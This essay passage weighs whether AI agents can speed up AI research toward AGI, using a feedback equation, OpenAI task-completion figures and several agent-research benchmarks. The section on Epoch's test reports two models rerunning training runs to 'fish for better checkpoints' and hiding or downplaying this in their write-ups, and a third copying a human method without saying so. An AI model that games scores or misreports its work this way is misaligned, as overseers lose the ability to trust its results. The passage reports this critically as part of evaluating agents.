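In the first row, the effect compounds quickly. Starting from an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if nothing else limited it. But the underlying estimates are very uncertain. Progress accelerates only if the ratio of λ to β is above 1, and in two of the three research areas the 90% interval for that ratio extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

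### Why a swarm's λ can't settle the matter

The last row of the table uses a λ from the middle of Ord's range for swarms, 0.5 to 0.7. Ord's exponent and the λ of 1.40 measure different things, so this row doesn't show that Chan and colleagues are wrong or that the loop will fade. Ord's comes from comparing how long a given job takes with one agent and with many. The λ of 1.40 comes from the history of whole research fields, with labour measured by the number of people who published papers. That count misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

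Computing power also grew quickly over the same period. If a field gained both researchers and chips, an equation that counts only researchers will overstate their contribution. This may be why λ came out above 1, which would otherwise mean that researchers become more productive as their numbers grow, rather than less productive because they duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the estimates upwards. They also list omissions that could bias them downwards, such as progress made after a model's initial training.

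A swarm's λ also can't simply be combined with their β, because the estimate of β depends on the value of λ. Suppose research labour grew steadily by 5% a month and efficiency by 7%. For g to stay constant in the equation, λ × 5 must equal β × 7, so λ is 1.4 times β. A λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits that history, but so does a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. In the second case progress would still accelerate, though more gently. Someone who prefers the lower λ would have to estimate β again from the same history.

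Another weakness of the equation as a guide to AGI is that A combines two kinds of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates them. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Gains in efficiency are like adding more automated researchers of the same ability. If none of them can think of a way to give a model continual learning, having ten times as many may not help.

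The number of agents is unlikely to be the obstacle. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on research work that would take a person a day, so OpenAI's capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that each agent is already as good as an expert and costs no more to run than today's models.

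### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on how close its agents are to that standard. It estimates that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the increase may reflect a change in what researchers delegate. People who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work.

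Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's report and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Research work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
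| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The rate is lowest for the work that most directly reduces the cost of running agents, which is how A raises L in the equation. Agents can still contribute to such work with a person's help, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

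Researchers value the agents. iXBT reports a survey of 101 research staff, whose median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their coding agents for three months. But when OpenAI asked who had thought of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them. When asked about GPT-6.2 Astra, one pretraining researcher said that Codex had supplied key insights, and another said that his own idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

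This testimony comes from a company that sells the agents, and people may remember their own ideas better than a program's. Still, it is consistent with the task figures. Agents do much of the work of turning an idea into a result, while people mostly choose which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's records suggest a similar division. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

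### Can agents choose good experiments?

AI researchers use "taste" for the judgement involved in picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret results, separately from how well they code. It used eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

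Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent, with at least two experts on each task. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models had doubled roughly every three months.

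In the equation, an agent that needs half as many experiments is as useful as a chip that runs them twice as fast. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how soon each model reached them, and found that this measure had doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. The models are therefore improving much faster at reaching a good result early than at surpassing it, and developing a new kind of model would probably require surpassing it.

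The tasks also came with a problem already chosen, a numerical score and quick feedback. *TasteVal* does not test the choice of problem, which OpenAI's staff say people still do better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer. Agents read earlier papers in four fields, including code generation and automated research, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with the papers that researchers in each field published in 2026. The agents fell well short, mainly because they did not turn the directions a field was taking into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued, and less because they missed the directions themselves.

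Matching what researchers did next is an imperfect standard for good taste. A proposal that nobody pursued may have been better than the ones researchers chose, and a field can follow fashion. Experts also disagree about which proposals are better. For a set of paired proposals in AI safety, Anthropic estimates that researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred choice only 77% of the time.

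### Can agents invent a method?

Another approach is to give agents a whole research problem and see what they produce. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it.

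On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their reasoning records show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score higher. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. If people have to check every claim an agent makes before trusting it, a thousand agents can produce far more research than people can check.

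Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, even with a good idea to work from. Carrying out a new training method is apparently still difficult for agents that can finish long software tasks.

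*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the answers could not have leaked. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering unaided but made little progress on either question. The original papers' authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers outright. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

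Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge an answer unlike their own harshly. Epoch's test covers only one invention. But these studies come closest to the work the indirect route needs, and agents did much worse in them than on tasks with a score to improve. The models in Epoch's main test are several months old, so the results are a poor guide to what the next generation will do.

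### Is AI research already getting faster?

If agents were strengthening the loop, AI progress should be speeding up. Naam points to a discouraging comparison inside OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* also reports a 124-fold rise in tokens since December for the typical research employee. The 1.6-fold figure is Naam's own figure for OpenAI's data. OpenAI's written account states only that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

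The 124-fold rise in tokens overstates the growth in research labour, because the typical researcher had hardly used agents in December. Measured against tokens, the 1.6-fold increase in experiments implies an exponent of only about 0.1. A fairer measure of labour would include the people. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday, so total labour per human workday had risen from a little over one workday to about four. This gives an exponent of about a third. That is still low, and agents may not have caused all of the increase in experiments, since OpenAI's computing power also grew. But some of their work may have made each experiment better instead of adding more of them.

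Measures of finished models are mixed too. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The change looks larger at Anthropic, where METR examined internal data and estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the acceleration can continue. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs explain much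 of the acceleration, as *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out.

The sharpest acceleration is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce the company's major results in mathematics. OpenAI's plot of these losses shows them falling much faster in 2026.

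The plot is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show why, since more computing power, better methods from human researchers and better methods from agents would all lower the curve. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing and a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

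This measure had also improved unusually slowly before 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in later training and in reasoning. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Researchers could learn more about the cause by training models with the same computing power using training recipes from different dates, and recording which changes came from agents.

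### Chips, waiting and judgement

Even excellent automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. A training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers may have to run bigger experiments as their models grow. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because researchers can already use scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, to predict from small tests how some changes will work in large models. Agents might find better ways to do this.

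Good taste also helps, because an agent that picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* measured this with one chip running one experiment at a time, so an efficiency of 2.3 means finishing sooner on the same hardware. It does not mean a company could do the same research in the same time with fewer chips. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for the results of one round before planning the next.

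Waiting for training runs limits how much faster workers can speed up AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent working and 40 waiting for training runs. Agents that work ten times as fast would finish in 46 days, a speedup of 2.2 times. Even if the work were instant, the speedup would be only 2.5 times. According to Understanding AI, Brown told interviewers that he didn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon but did not rule out three times. In this example, a threefold speedup would be possible only if waiting took no more than a third of the original 100 days.

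The longest waits are for full training runs, which can take three months or more. If every generation of models needed a new run, a lab could produce at most four generations a year, however capable its agents were. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could get around this limit by continuing to improve the same model after pretraining, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run. They don't know how far either approach can go.

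Agents' poor judgement makes the shortage of chips worse. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and often submit seemingly finished work that contains mistakes. AI research has many easily computed scores, so agents can try many ideas and keep whatever works, but every bad idea uses chips that a better one could have used. With enough attempts, some useless method will also get a high score by luck, as the models in Epoch's test had evidently found.

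The other reply is that judgement may not stay scarce for long. One OpenAI researcher believed he was still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last. *Perplexity and Intelligence* compares the field with mathematics, where one improved model suddenly began to settle long-standing questions, and says a similar burst of progress in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The comparison is partly reasonable, because deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. But a pretraining method has to be tested in a training run, whereas a proof checker can confirm a theorem in hours without a new experiment.

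Naam thinks the loop is currently five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that gains from automation haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They disagree partly about timing, because agents that can't do a task today may be able to do it after one more generation built with human help. The loop could also produce AGI without sustaining itself. If AGI is only a few improvements away, agents that double the pace of research for two years could be enough, even if progress then slowed.

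### Would success vindicate the agents?

Suppose that in 2028 ten thousand agents design and train a new model, and that one copy of it in a simple loop can do every cognitive task people can. The agents would have led to AGI by doing the work that a company's researchers do now, but the AGI would be a monolithic model. This would show that agents can do useful research, but if anything it would count against the patchwork theory, since the general ability would belong to a single model and not to the network of agents that produced it.

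The agents' architecture would deserve more credit for the research if a single agent with the same budget kept missing ideas that the team's agents found by building on one another's results.

A team of agents might also do the whole job without people, from choosing the problem to judging whether the new model is good. It would come close to the builder agent that the coverage argument requires, because it could respond to any unfamiliar task by training a model to do it. One could fairly call such a team generally intelligent even before it finished its new model, at least if it also worked outside AI research and did not take months to learn what a person learns in a day.

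People still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI, and they decide which results to pursue. If a model developed this way turned out to be AGI, it would be fairest to say that human researchers had built it with the help of agents, and that its general ability came from training.
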